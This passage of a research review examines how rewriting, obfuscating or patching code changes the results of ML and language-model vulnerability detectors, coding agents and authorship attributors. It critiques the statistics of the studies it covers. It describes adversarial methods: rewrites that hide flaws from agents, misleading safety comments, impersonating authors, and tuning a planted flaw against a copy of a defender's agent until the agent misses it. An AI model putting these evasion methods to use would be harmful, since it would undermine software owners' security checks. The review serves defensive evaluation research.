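| Original | Rewritten | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Same rewrite as the test set | Rewritten | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Different rewrite | Rewritten | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on the same rewrite restored 69.0% of the loss on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different one increased the loss by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

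These percentages are averages over the six models, so a model that lost very little counts as much as one that lost a lot. CoTexT's loss of F1 more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. The increase from 0.043 to 0.059 in the table is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than 77.5%. For GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, training on a different rewrite slightly reduced the loss of F1 on VulDeePecker.

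The models had mostly learned to handle a particular rewrite. This suggests a weakness in adversarial training, since an attacker can pick a rewrite that the defender left out. But the procedure is harsher than normal practice because it rewrites the entire training set. The new models never train on ordinary code, which may explain some of the extra loss of accuracy. Risse and Böhme also applied a random rewrite from the list to each training function, leaving out only the one used in the test. This restored part of the lost accuracy, perhaps because several of the rewrites are similar.

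### A patch should change the answer

A detector should give the same answer after a harmless rewrite. After a patch that removes the flaw, its answer should change. This function overflows `buf` when `len` is more than 64:

```c
void keep(char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
}
```

The patch adds one line before the copy:

```c
    if (len > sizeof(buf)) return;
```

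Consider two very crude detectors, and a rewrite that renames `len` to `n` throughout:

| Rule | Vulnerable | Patched | Vulnerable, renamed | Patched, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every `memcpy` | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Flag `memcpy` unless the text `len >` appears | Flags | Clears | Flags | Flags |

The rule that flags every `memcpy` would score perfectly on a renaming test, because renaming never changes its output, but it can't distinguish the patched function from the vulnerable one. The rule that looks for `len >` classifies the original pair correctly but wrongly flags the patched function once `len` is renamed. Missing a difference that matters and responding to one that doesn't are therefore separate faults, and a model can have one without the other.

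The two faults also do different harm. An attacker can exploit a detector that responds to irrelevant text, but a detector that misses the effect of a patch is unreliable even without an attacker, and a developer can't use it to check a fix.

To test for this second fault, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, which contains 26,200 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Half are the vulnerable functions from Devign, and the other half are the same functions after the fix. They trained the six classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both.

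| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 65.7% | 63.3–69.3% |
| Devign | VulnPatchPairs | 43.4% | 29.4–52.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | VulnPatchPairs | 59.8% | 57.1–61.6% |
| VulnPatchPairs | Devign | 55.9% | 54.6–57.5% |

Models trained on the usual data did worse than chance on the pairs. Training on pairs improved results on other pairs but not on Devign, where these models did barely better than always answering "not vulnerable".

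A score below 50% needs an explanation of its own. If C is the share of pairs with both answers right and R the share with both reversed, then

accuracy = (1 + C − R) / 2.

A model that assigns the same label to both versions of every function has C = R = 0 and scores 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so R must exceed C by 41 percentage points, which means it labelled the vulnerable function safe and the patched one vulnerable in at least 41% of pairs. Its predictions must therefore depend on some difference between the two halves of the dataset. The halves may differ because they were prepared separately. The vulnerable functions came from the existing dataset, while Risse and Böhme extracted the patched ones from the projects. The models did fail to recognise patches, but the scores far below 50% may partly reflect how the dataset was made.

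### How many of the labels are right

Risse and Böhme also read 100 randomly chosen Devign functions labeled "vulnerable". They found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide about the other 9 after ten minutes on each. The error rate is high even though four security researchers had spent 600 hours on the original labels. Those researchers classified commits, which are sets of changes submitted together, and the functions labeled "vulnerable" came from the commits classified as fixing a vulnerability.

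Many datasets get their labels from security fixes because this takes little effort. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fix may touch several functions, and all of them can end up labelled vulnerable even if only one was. The survey reports label accuracy below 60% in widely used datasets. In one large benchmark, the code supplied isn't enough to determine the label reliably for about one vulnerability in six, however good the detector. Overlap between training and test data is another problem, because a model can score well by remembering a near-copy of a test function. Of the 90 datasets to which this concern applied, 49 didn't address it.

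Wrong labels probably make the effect of rewrites look smaller than it is. If a share e of labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured change in accuracy is about 1 − 2e times the true change. If 23% to 32% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are wrong and all its other labels are right, e is 10% to 15%, and the measured loss of 2.5 points corresponds to a true loss of 3.2 to 3.5 points. Risse and Böhme also expect their comparisons to hold despite the label errors.

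Label errors lower scores more in the test on pairs. If the "vulnerable" function has no flaw, a perfect detector labels both versions safe, and the test counts one answer as wrong. With the same error rates, a perfect detector would score only 84% to 89% on VulnPatchPairs. That is still about twice the classifiers' 43.4%, so wrong labels can't be the main reason for their failure.

### Current models on patched pairs

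Language models in 2026 do better than those classifiers, but even the strongest one in the table below gave both versions the same answer in more than half of the pairs.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) gave 68 language models one function at a time and asked whether it was vulnerable. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools to search the whole project. One agent proposed exploitable statements, and a second tried to confirm each one or rule it out. The table shows percentages of pairs. The last three figures for Opus 5.5 are calculated from the shares of vulnerable and patched functions that it flagged.

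| Model | Access | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One function | 11 | 82 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One function | 18 | 53 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | One function | 25 | 53 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whole project | 42 | About 52 | About 4 | About 2 |

In tests by Cichoń and Dmitruk, 65 of the 68 models got fewer pairs right than the 25% expected from random guessing. Guessing would also mislabel both functions in another 25% of pairs, so they subtract these reversed pairs from the correct ones. For 37 of the models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the others had learned a little about the flaws. On VulnPatchPairs itself, the seven models accessed through an API, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, got 8% to 15% of pairs right.

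The usual scores can hide this. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint-highest F1 on five of the six sets of pairs. On the largest set its F1 was 0.672, while a program that flagged every function would have scored 0.667.

Opus 5.5 is clearly better than chance, with an accuracy of about 70% by the formula above, compared with 58% for Opus 4.8. The two tests used different pairs and gave the models different access, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer model alone. The choice of model still matters a great deal. With the same instructions and equivalent tools, Pinzger and colleagues got 23.5% of pairs right with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, 26% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 29.5% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also cite a higher published score, 64.4%, for a system called Phoenix, but point out that it had used both versions of each test pair and a description of the flaw, which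 gave it part of the answer.

Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions but also 54% of the patched ones. These pairs are hard partly because the patch left every exploitable statement unchanged in 113 of the 200 vulnerable functions. Such a patch might add a length check above a `memcpy`, as in the earlier example, and the detector has to work out that the check makes the copy safe.

Some of the alarms on patched functions may also point to real flaws that nobody has recorded. Pinzger and colleagues rescored the results, counting an alarm on a patched function as an error only if it described the flaw that the patch had fixed. For the vulnerable function, they required a correct explanation but not the correct line. Opus 5.5 then got 75.5% of pairs right. In many patched functions, it had therefore flagged something other than the fixed flaw, which could be a false alarm or a real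 flaw. The true result probably lies between 42% and 75.5%, but a developer would still have to investigate every alarm.

A language model may also have information that its verdict does not reflect. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to predict whether a function is vulnerable. On the same input, the probe was 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than the model's yes-or-no answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a similar gap with simpler probes, which ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in a median of 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. But when the patch had removed code instead of adding it, the median fell to 55%. Their probes seem to recognise the sort of code that patches add, which is another cue that an attacker could imitate.

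Training on pairs doesn't remove the fault either. *PatchCon* (2026) presents a small model of the same name, trained specifically to separate vulnerable functions from patched ones, and reports that most of the model's failures still come from giving both the same label.

### When obfuscation improves detection

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to understand, often makes flaws easier for language models to find. The researchers applied 19 techniques to 565 vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. Some techniques change names, comments and layout, some disguise data, and others rearrange the order of execution. The researchers combined related techniques to make 12 variants of each file and tested 15 language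 models from four families.

A detection counted only if the model named the right type of flaw. The table gives the share of all cases in which obfuscation caused a model to lose a correct detection or gain one it had missed.

| Language | Lost | Gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 10.7% | 8.1% | 2.6 points |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% | 2.8 points |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% | 1.3 points |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% | 0.8 points |

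The net losses are as small as those in the tests by Risse and Böhme only because losses and gains nearly cancel out. An attacker cares about the losses before gains are subtracted. The percentages understate these losses because they are shares of all flaws, including those the models missed from the start. On the original files, the models detected about 58% of the Solidity flaws but only 15% to 19% of those in the other languages. As a share of the detected flaws, obfuscation hid about 18% in Solidity and roughly half in the other languages.

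Li and colleagues attribute both effects to surface cues. A function name like `check_owner` indicates what the code is meant to do, so renaming it removes a useful hint. But a name like `safe_copy` may lead the model to classify an unsafe copy as safe, and replacing it with a meaningless name could make the prediction depend more on the statements. The explanation is plausible and has some support, since deleting comments raised DeepSeek-V3's detection rate on Python from 24% to 29%.

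The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. All the files were vulnerable, and a model could list several flaws and get credit if one was right. Strange-looking code may simply have made the models list more flaws. When Li and colleagues counted any reported flaw as a detection, obfuscation improved most models' results, which fits this explanation. Testing safe files as well would have shown whether false alarms also rose.

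GPT-4o also wrote every variant, so the gains may come from something it does whenever it rewrites code. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported a flaw in 39% of the original C files and in 80% after GPT-4o renamed the variables, a suspiciously large effect for new names. A GPT-4o copy of each file with no obfuscation would have been a useful control. Many of the other changed answers could have been borderline ones that almost any edit would flip.

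Gains from obfuscation do appear in other work with firmer checks, though on a task that isn't about security. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate short programs into Python and then ran the translations. Obfuscating the input lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 92.9% to 90.0% but raised that of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 53.9% to 67.2%.

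Virtualisation, which replaces a program with instructions for a custom interpreter, hid the most flaws. Its success rate reached about 80% in C and C++, compared with about 75% for mixing programming languages. These figures are valid only if the flaws survived such drastic rewriting. Li and colleagues say that they checked and corrected every variant by hand, but 12 variants of 565 files make 6,780 programs, some of them 500 lines or longer. They don't report triggering the flaws.

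#### Model size and reasoning

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters lost detections much more often than larger ones, and that growth beyond that size brought little further benefit. However, only two of the models were smaller, both of them Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also contradict this finding in their summary of the same results, where they write that models with 8 billion parameters or more were *less* stable.

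The counting method may explain the confusion. A model can lose only the detections it originally made, so a weak model that finds 10% of flaws can lose at most 10% of cases, while a strong one can lose many more. Dividing each model's losses by its original detections would allow a fair comparison. Until somebody does that, the boundary is a weak basis for choosing a detector.

Li and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did better than ordinary models on unmodified code, but that those in the Qwen and Llama families lost more detections after obfuscation. The paper's own figures don't support the first claim, since the reasoning model had the higher detection rate on unmodified code in only about a third of the comparisons between models of the same size. Most of the reasoning models were also smaller models trained to copy DeepSeek-R1,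 so the results may not apply to the reasoning models that companies now sell.

#### Two coding agents

Li and colleagues also tested two agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-Codex. Both usually found more flaws than the 15 models, before and after obfuscation. On files where the models had lost the most detections, the agents lost few, with some exceptions. Inserting assembly code into Solidity programs made Copilot miss two of five flaws it had found before, and Codex three of five.

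The comparison favours the agents because Li and colleagues chose the files on which the 15 models' answers had changed the most. Almost any system that played no part in the selection would look steadier on them. With five files per language, a single file moves a result by 20 percentage points, so the test can show that obfuscation sometimes defeats these agents but is too small to show how often.

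## Tests of agents that must trigger the vulnerability

The two coding agents in the obfuscation study by Li and colleagues only had to name the right type of flaw. In a harder test, an agent receives a whole software project and must produce a proof-of-concept input that triggers the flaw when the program runs.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a benchmark for this from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source C and C++ projects. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines, so the agent has to decide what to read. The researchers compile each program with sanitizers, which add checks to memory operations and stop the program with an error report when a check fails. An input x succeeds if

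crash(program before the patch, x) = yes and crash(program after the patch, x) = no.

In one example, the flaw was in the code that the image program GraphicsMagick uses to read MNG files. The agent had to build a file with a valid signature and one section that was too short. Its first file caused no crash, so it added a byte, tried again and triggered the flaw.

A crash confirms that a reported flaw is real, which a classifier's "vulnerable" label cannot do. But when an agent finds nothing, there is no input to run, and a missed flaw looks the same as sound code. Sanitizers also detect only some kinds of flaw. They would miss a login check that accepts the wrong password, for example, because it doesn't cause a crash.

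Even a confirmed flaw doesn't show that the agent searched thoroughly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) let agents build and run the software, and asked them to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. Over 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 triggered some crash in 67.9% and produced a working fix in 65.9%. Its fix also stopped the known crash in only 22.2% of tasks, so about two-thirds of its working fixes were for another flaw. Removing a $10 spending limit per task raised the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the known flaw from 15.7% to 26.2%.

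### The same flaw in neighbouring commits

Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a project and miss it in the next. They took versions in which the agent had succeeded and ran the agent on the commits just before and after. Replaying the proof-of-concept input confirmed that each of these versions had the same flaw.

In Mongoose, a networking library, for example, a commit moved code that copies and sends data into its own function, which put two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the original code, but in the changed version it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

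Chance could explain some of these reversals, because agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent had a 63.3% chance of success on every version, two runs would disagree

2 × 0.633 × 0.367 ≈ 46%

of the time, even on identical code. The published charts show one result per commit, and the starting versions were ones where the agent had already succeeded. The observation is therefore a good reason to run a controlled experiment but weak evidence by itself.

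### Rewrites taken from real commits

For that experiment, Zhu and colleagues collected rewrites that programmers make in ordinary work. They kept 2,047 commits from a public dataset of 702,062, each changing at least ten lines of C or C++. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described each change in general terms, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 48 kinds. They used the 21 most common, which cover 84% of the commits. Eleven change a program's structure, for instance by moving repeated statements into a shared function. Six are meant to make the program more robust, for instance by checking a return value, and four are meant to make it faster.

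The same language model then applied each rewrite to the test projects without being given the flaw's location. Nobody used the agents' answers to choose the edits, so this is a test of fixed rewrites, not a search attack.

Each rewritten project had to pass four checks:

1. It had to build.
2. It had to pass the project's own test suite.
3. It had to give the same outputs as the original on inputs collected by fuzzing the original for 48 hours.
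4. The original proof-of-concept input still had to trigger the flaw.

When a check failed, the model got the error message and tried again. These checks provide much stronger evidence than the attacks on trained classifiers did, since none of those experiments triggered the flaw in the rewritten code.

Fuzzing could still miss some differences, because its inputs came from the original program and may never reach a branch that the rewrite added. Zhu and colleagues also read 63 rewrites in three projects by hand and judged 58 equivalent. The other five changed how the program handles a missing value. In one, a missing name that used to crash the program now gets a default. The researchers accept these five because their proof-of-concept inputs don't depend on missing values, but strictly speaking, the rewrite that added the default repaired a different crash.

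Replaying one input also doesn't show that the flaw is as easy to trigger as before. A rewrite that adds checks before memory operations might block most of the inputs that used to work. An agent could then fail because the flaw is harder to reach rather than because the code is harder to understand. This is unlikely to be the main reason success fell, since the structural rewrites lowered it by 14.1 percentage points on average, about as much as the robustness rewrites did (13.8).

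### How far success fell

The experiment covered nine combinations of a model and a harness, the tool that lets the model open files and run commands. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the average over the 21 rewrites. Some of those averages are calculated from the relative falls that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Model | Harness | Original code | Rewritten code |
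|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 53.3 | 32.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Code | 48 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Claude Code | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | DeepSeek Harness | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.2 |

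Rewriting the code lowered the agents' mean success rate from 32.8% to 19.1%. Six standard synthetic rewrites, such as renaming variables and adding dead code, lowered it only to 26.9%. Strong agents were no more resistant, as Claude Mythos 5.2 lost more than half of its successes. The harness affected results at least as much as the rewrites did. GPT-6 Sol found 53.3% of the flaws in the original code with Codex but 20.0% with DeepSeek Harness.

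Not every rewrite hurt every agent, and one raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. The size of a rewrite predicted its effect poorly, and some of the most damaging rewrites changed only a few hundred lines.

Combining rewrites from different families lowered the agent's success rate further. Zhu and colleagues took one rewrite from each of three families and tested them on GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex. The success rate was between 33.3% and 36.7% with a single rewrite, averaged 26.7% with pairs, and fell to 20.0% with all three. With a combination of three synthetic rewrites, it was 33.3%, no lower than with renaming alone.

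### How many tasks these percentages describe

Zhu and colleagues don't state how many tasks the main experiment used, but it was probably ten. They ran each task three times, and most of the success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth (63.3% is 19 out of 30, and 20.0% is 6 out of 30). With ten tasks, the fall from 63.3% to 36.8% amounts to two or three tasks. In the combination test, the best single rewrite and all three together differ by four runs. A few rates, such as 14.8%, fit nine tasks instead of ten, so some rewrites were apparently tested on fewer tasks than the original code.

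The paper reports a significance level of p = 0.004. This follows from the fact that all nine combinations did worse on rewritten code. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, the probability of all nine moving in the same direction would be

2 / 2⁹ = 0.0039.

The calculation treats the agents as the sample and the tasks as fixed, so it is good evidence that the rewrites hamper agents on these tasks, but not that they would do so on other software. The nine combinations also aren't fully independent, since GPT-6 Sol appears three times.

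To save money, Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had solved within 20 minutes, so the measured fall applies to flaws within reach of a strong agent. This filter may also exaggerate the fall. If some versions of a program happen to be easier than others, it would tend to keep tasks whose original version was easy, and almost any edit would then make the flaw harder to find. Consistent with this, success also fell when the researchers applied four of the rewrites in reverse, for instance by copying a shared function back into the places that call it.

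A second experiment used eight tasks drawn at random, without the filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 20.8% to 9.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 8.3% to 2.6%, so the filter doesn't explain most of the effect. But eight tasks are very few, and Opus 5's 8.3% is only two successful runs out of 24.

Another possible explanation is that the model memorised these public flaws during training, and rewriting the code makes that memory less useful. Shi and colleagues found little sign of such memorisation in similar tasks. Without a cost limit, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 34.8% of those disclosed later.

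### Agents that could not test their inputs

In the main experiment, the agents had instructions to read only the source code and not to build or run the project. This is a major restriction because the standard CyberGym lets an agent submit an input, see whether the program crashes and try again, as the agent did with the MNG file. Under the stricter rule, that agent could not have learned that its first file didn't work.

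The failures seem to result from the rule that agents could not run the program. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks. In 80% of them, the agent stopped on its own and submitted an input that did not trigger the vulnerability. In the other 20%, it ran out of budget. An agent that could run the program would have discovered immediately that most of those inputs failed. The experiment therefore shows how rewrites affect an agent's reading of code, and rewrites may lower the success rate less for agents that can test their ideas.

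*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run code on rewritten versions of 16 Python security puzzles, in which the agent must recover a secret text. A reference solution confirmed that each version was still solvable. Across 13 model configurations, the success rate was 98.0% on the original puzzles and 97.3% after renaming. Renaming and adding redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together lowered it to 55.7%. So even agents that can test their work may fail on rewritten code. In this study, 97.9% of all failures came from reaching a limit on the amount of text the agent could process, and only 1.1% came from repeated wrong answers. The puzzles were much smaller than the CyberGym projects, and three of them required little more than running a supplied file.

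Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of helping GPT-5.6 Sol, using the six rewrites that had hampered it most within their families:

- **More money.** The default budget was $2 per task. On the original code, success stopped rising at that level. On rewritten code it rose to about 42% at $4 and then levelled off, still some 20 points below the original.
- **More reasoning.** At the maximum setting, the agent succeeded on 58.3% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the rewritten ones. The maximum did slightly worse than the next setting on original code, probably because long reasoning used up the budget.
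- **More runs.** The gap between original and rewritten code stayed at 33 to 35 points whether the researchers averaged over one run or nine.

A larger budget could hardly help an agent that stops early because it wrongly believes it has finished. Failed runs produced less text than successful ones, averaging 7,091 output tokens compared with 8,685.

Averaging over nine runs gives a more precise estimate of how often a single run succeeds. Somebody looking for a flaw would want to know how often at least one run succeeds, which can't be worked out from the average alone. If each run independently had a 20% chance, nine runs would find the flaw 1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87% of the time. If the agent instead fails on the same tasks every time, extra runs add almost nothing.

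In another test, the agent could first spend $8 rewriting the code to make flaws easier to find, and then analysed its own version. When the researchers told it which rewrite they had used, it regained 25.9 points on the synthetic rewrites but only 3.5 on those from real commits, where it remained 30.1 points below its success on the original code. Renaming is straightforward to undo because the agent can recognise meaningless names and replace them, but it has no such clue when a function looks like one a programmer might well have written.

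### A defence that also hampers defenders

Zhu and colleagues propose these rewrites as a defence. Many organisations can't afford to scan all their software with the best agents, but attackers may be able to. Rewriting the code could slow an attacker's agent and give the owner time to find and fix the flaws.

This works best when attackers can read only the rewritten code, which is harder to scan, while the owner can still scan the original. An open-source project usually publishes its whole history, so an attacker could look for the flaw in an older commit. An attacker could also build the program and test inputs on it, which the experiment did not allow.

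The same weakness affects a defender's agent. A contributor who plants a flaw chooses how to write the code around it, and there may be no simpler version for the project's agent to scan. The contributor could also try several versions on a private copy of the agent and submit one where the agent misses the flaw. The averages over 21 rewrites don't measure this worst case.

Lower success makes a clean scan less reassuring. Suppose that one submission in ten contains a planted flaw, and that the agent reports only flaws it can trigger. After a scan that finds nothing, the probability that the submission contains a flaw is

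0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9),

where d is the agent's chance of finding it.

| Condition for GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 63.3% | 3.9% |
| One rewrite | 36.8% | 6.6% |
| Three rewrites combined | 20.0% | 8.2% |

With three rewrites, a clean scan barely changes the initial 10% probability that the program is vulnerable. That 10% is an invented figure. A defender whose agent can run the program may do better than this estimate, but could also do worse, because the success rates come mostly from tasks that this agent was known to be able to solve.

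### Agents that report flaws in Rust

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) tests whether agents can locate flaws without having to trigger them. It contains 42 known vulnerabilities in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, packaged as 173 programs that compile, 95 of them vulnerable and 78 patched. GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could explore and compile each program before reporting whether it was vulnerable and which lines were at fault.

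The four models classified 56% to 65% of the programs correctly, while always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 55%. Their F1 scores for finding the right lines ranged from 17% to 23%. Neutral rewrites, such as new names and different loops, changed the mean F1 score for lines by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.3.

Rewrites with misleading hints did more harm, lowering the mean line score by 5.6 points, or about 27% of its original value. They added comments that falsely described the code as checked, and names that suggested safety. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini alone, the drops were small enough to be due to chance. The score combines missed lines with false alarms, and one of the rewrites adds unsafe-looking code that never compiles, so some of the loss may come from agents that flagged this decoy.

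These results are compatible with the larger falls that Zhu and colleagues found. Scores that start near 20% have little room to fall, and most of the neutral rewrites were of the simple kind that also had less effect in the other experiment. *RUSTMIZAN* used one run per program. It checks compilation and the position of the vulnerable lines, but not whether the flaw still triggers. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, had a line score of about 40% on the 95 unmodified vulnerable programs, compared with 24% to 30% for the other four models, and more reasoning made no difference. There are no results for Opus 5 on the rewritten programs.

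### Robustness depends on model, harness and codebase

The best-designed measurement of how rewrites affect agents comes from ordinary bug fixing. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 54 Python tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem and pass the project's tests. To make each version of the code, a program picked three of 14 rewrites at random and applied them in random places. The researchers kept a version only if the relevant tests gave the same results as before.

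They tested four models in two harnesses, with 20 runs on the original of each task and one run on each of 20 rewritten versions. This makes

54 × 4 × 2 × 40 = 17,280 runs.

Success fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, much less than in the vulnerability tests, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The agents could run the code, the edits affected only about 7% of the lines, and the tasks came with a description of the problem. Mahmud and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum for the harm an adversary could do. They selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve.

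No model was consistently the most robust. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in the simpler harness, mini-SWE agent, and 5.2 points in the other, OpenCode. In mini-SWE agent, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A security team therefore can't rely on a model's robustness score from a different harness or different software.

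Agents may also do extra work even when their success rate doesn't change. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful runs rose in all eight combinations, by up to 23%. Some agents noticed the odd code, looked at the project's history and restored the earlier version. Others searched for a word from the problem description and found dead code that contained it.

Comparisons on individual tasks need many runs. Even with 20 runs on original code and 20 on rewritten code, the experiment could distinguish a change on a single task from chance only if it was about 25 points or more. Of 432 such comparisons, 14 passed that test, fewer than the 22 or so that chance alone might produce at the 5% level. The vulnerability experiment by Zhu and colleagues had three runs per task and version, so it can support a claim about the average fall but not about which rewrite hides which flaw.

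## Experiments on making the models harder to fool

Rewrites that fooled a model may stop working after a defender changes it, but a new search might soon find others. A fair test therefore lets the attacker search again with the defence in place. Sun, Oprea and Wong did this with Llama and found that renaming worked better after adversarial training than before. A fair test also measures accuracy on ordinary code, because some defences make the model worse at its normal task. Researchers have usually measured this accuracy without letting the attacker search again.

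### Training an attributor on disguised code

*RoPGen* hardens an attribution model by training it on programs in disguise. The researchers listed 23 style attributes that a tool can change automatically, such as how a programmer names variables, where declarations go and whether loops use `for` or `while`. They left out layout because any code formatter can change it. The training has three steps:

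1. **Imitation.** The method takes programs by a chosen set of authors and rewrites each one in the style of every other author on the list, but keeps the real author's name as the label. With 204 authors, one program gives 203 disguised copies.
2. **Perturbation.** It makes smaller changes by applying edits that fooled the original model to every training program. If such edits are hard to find, it changes one style attribute at a time.
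3. **Gradient augmentation.** In each round of training, it selects several smaller networks inside the full one. In the main example there are three, each made of the first 80% to 100% of the nodes in every layer. The full network trains on the original and imitated programs, the smaller ones train on the perturbed programs, and they all share the same weights.

The quantity that training reduces is

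L = ℓ(N(u), v) + Σ over j of ℓ(N_j(u′), v′),

where ℓ measures the error, N is the full network, N_j is a smaller one, u and u′ are programs from the first and second steps, and v and v′ are their real authors. The smaller networks have to name the author without the last nodes in each layer, which should stop the full network from relying on only a few of them.

The researchers applied this to the Abuhamad system and to PbNN, a network that represents a program by paths through its syntax tree. They used contest and GitHub code in C, C++ and Java. They attacked the models with the tree search by Quiring and colleagues, limited to three transformations per program, and with their own style attack, which compares a program's attributes with the target author's and changes the ones that differ. The style attack never queries the model and takes 1.5 seconds per program, compared with about 40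 minutes for the tree search. The table averages the reported success rates over the models and datasets.

| Attack | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, untargeted | 59.6% | 37.7% |
| Tree search, impersonation | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Style attack, untargeted | 68.0% | 17.5% |
| Style attack, impersonation | 35.2% | 4.7% |

The defence works much better against the style attack, the procedure that produced the disguised training programs, than against the other kind of attack. The paper's summary figures, a fall of 41.0 percentage points for untargeted attacks and 22.8 for impersonation, don't show this difference because they combine the two kinds.

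On the contest C++ code, hardening lowered the impersonation rate against the Abuhamad system from 22.2% to 19.4% when the attacker was limited to three transformations, but only from 38.8% to 37.7% when the attacker could make five. The hardened system was 92.1% accurate, so a match would favour the named author over an imitator who could make five transformations by only about 2.4 to 1 (0.921 / 0.377). Untargeted attacks with five transformations still succeeded 66.6% of the time after hardening, down from 90.5%.

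The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers ran the tree search again on the hardened models or reused programs it had found against the original models. Some partly hardened versions had higher impersonation rates than the unprotected model, with the highest at 27.0%, which would be surprising if the researchers had only reused old programs. If they did, an attacker who searched against the hardened model would do better than the table suggests.

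Most of the protection comes from the training data. For the Abuhamad system on contest C++ code, leaving out gradient augmentation raised the success rate of untargeted tree search from 58.3% to 62.7%, and of the untargeted style attack from 15.0% to 15.4%. Leaving out the imitated programs raised the style attack's success rate from 15.0% to 65.0%. After ordinary adversarial training on tree-search examples alone, the style attack succeeded every time. Training on one kind of rewrite did not prepare the model for another, as Risse and Böhme also found in their tests with fixed rewrites.

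The effect on accuracy depends on the model. The Abuhamad system became 2.6 percentage points more accurate on average, perhaps because it had more training examples. PbNN lost 6.5 points on average, and its accuracy on contest C++ code fell from 84.8% to 67.6%. Training PbNN on that code also took 98 minutes instead of about one.

### Attributors built on language models

A model that has already learned from large amounts of code might need less special training. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models to identify who wrote a program. They used six datasets with about 12,000 programs by 463 developers, and compared the results with PbNN's. The language models were at least 91% accurate on five datasets. The sixth, from LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises, was harder because many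 of its 198 authors had written nearly the same solutions.

For the attack, GPT-4o rewrote 4,072 of the LeetCode programs, once for each of 28 instructions, such as changing the loops or removing the comments. The researchers submitted all 114,016 results to LeetCode, which accepted only 42% as correct. They then checked that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other, which left 35,498 rewrites. The last column shows how often these rewrites turned a correct attribution into a wrong one.

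| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on LeetCode | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN | – | 32% | 42.2% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% |
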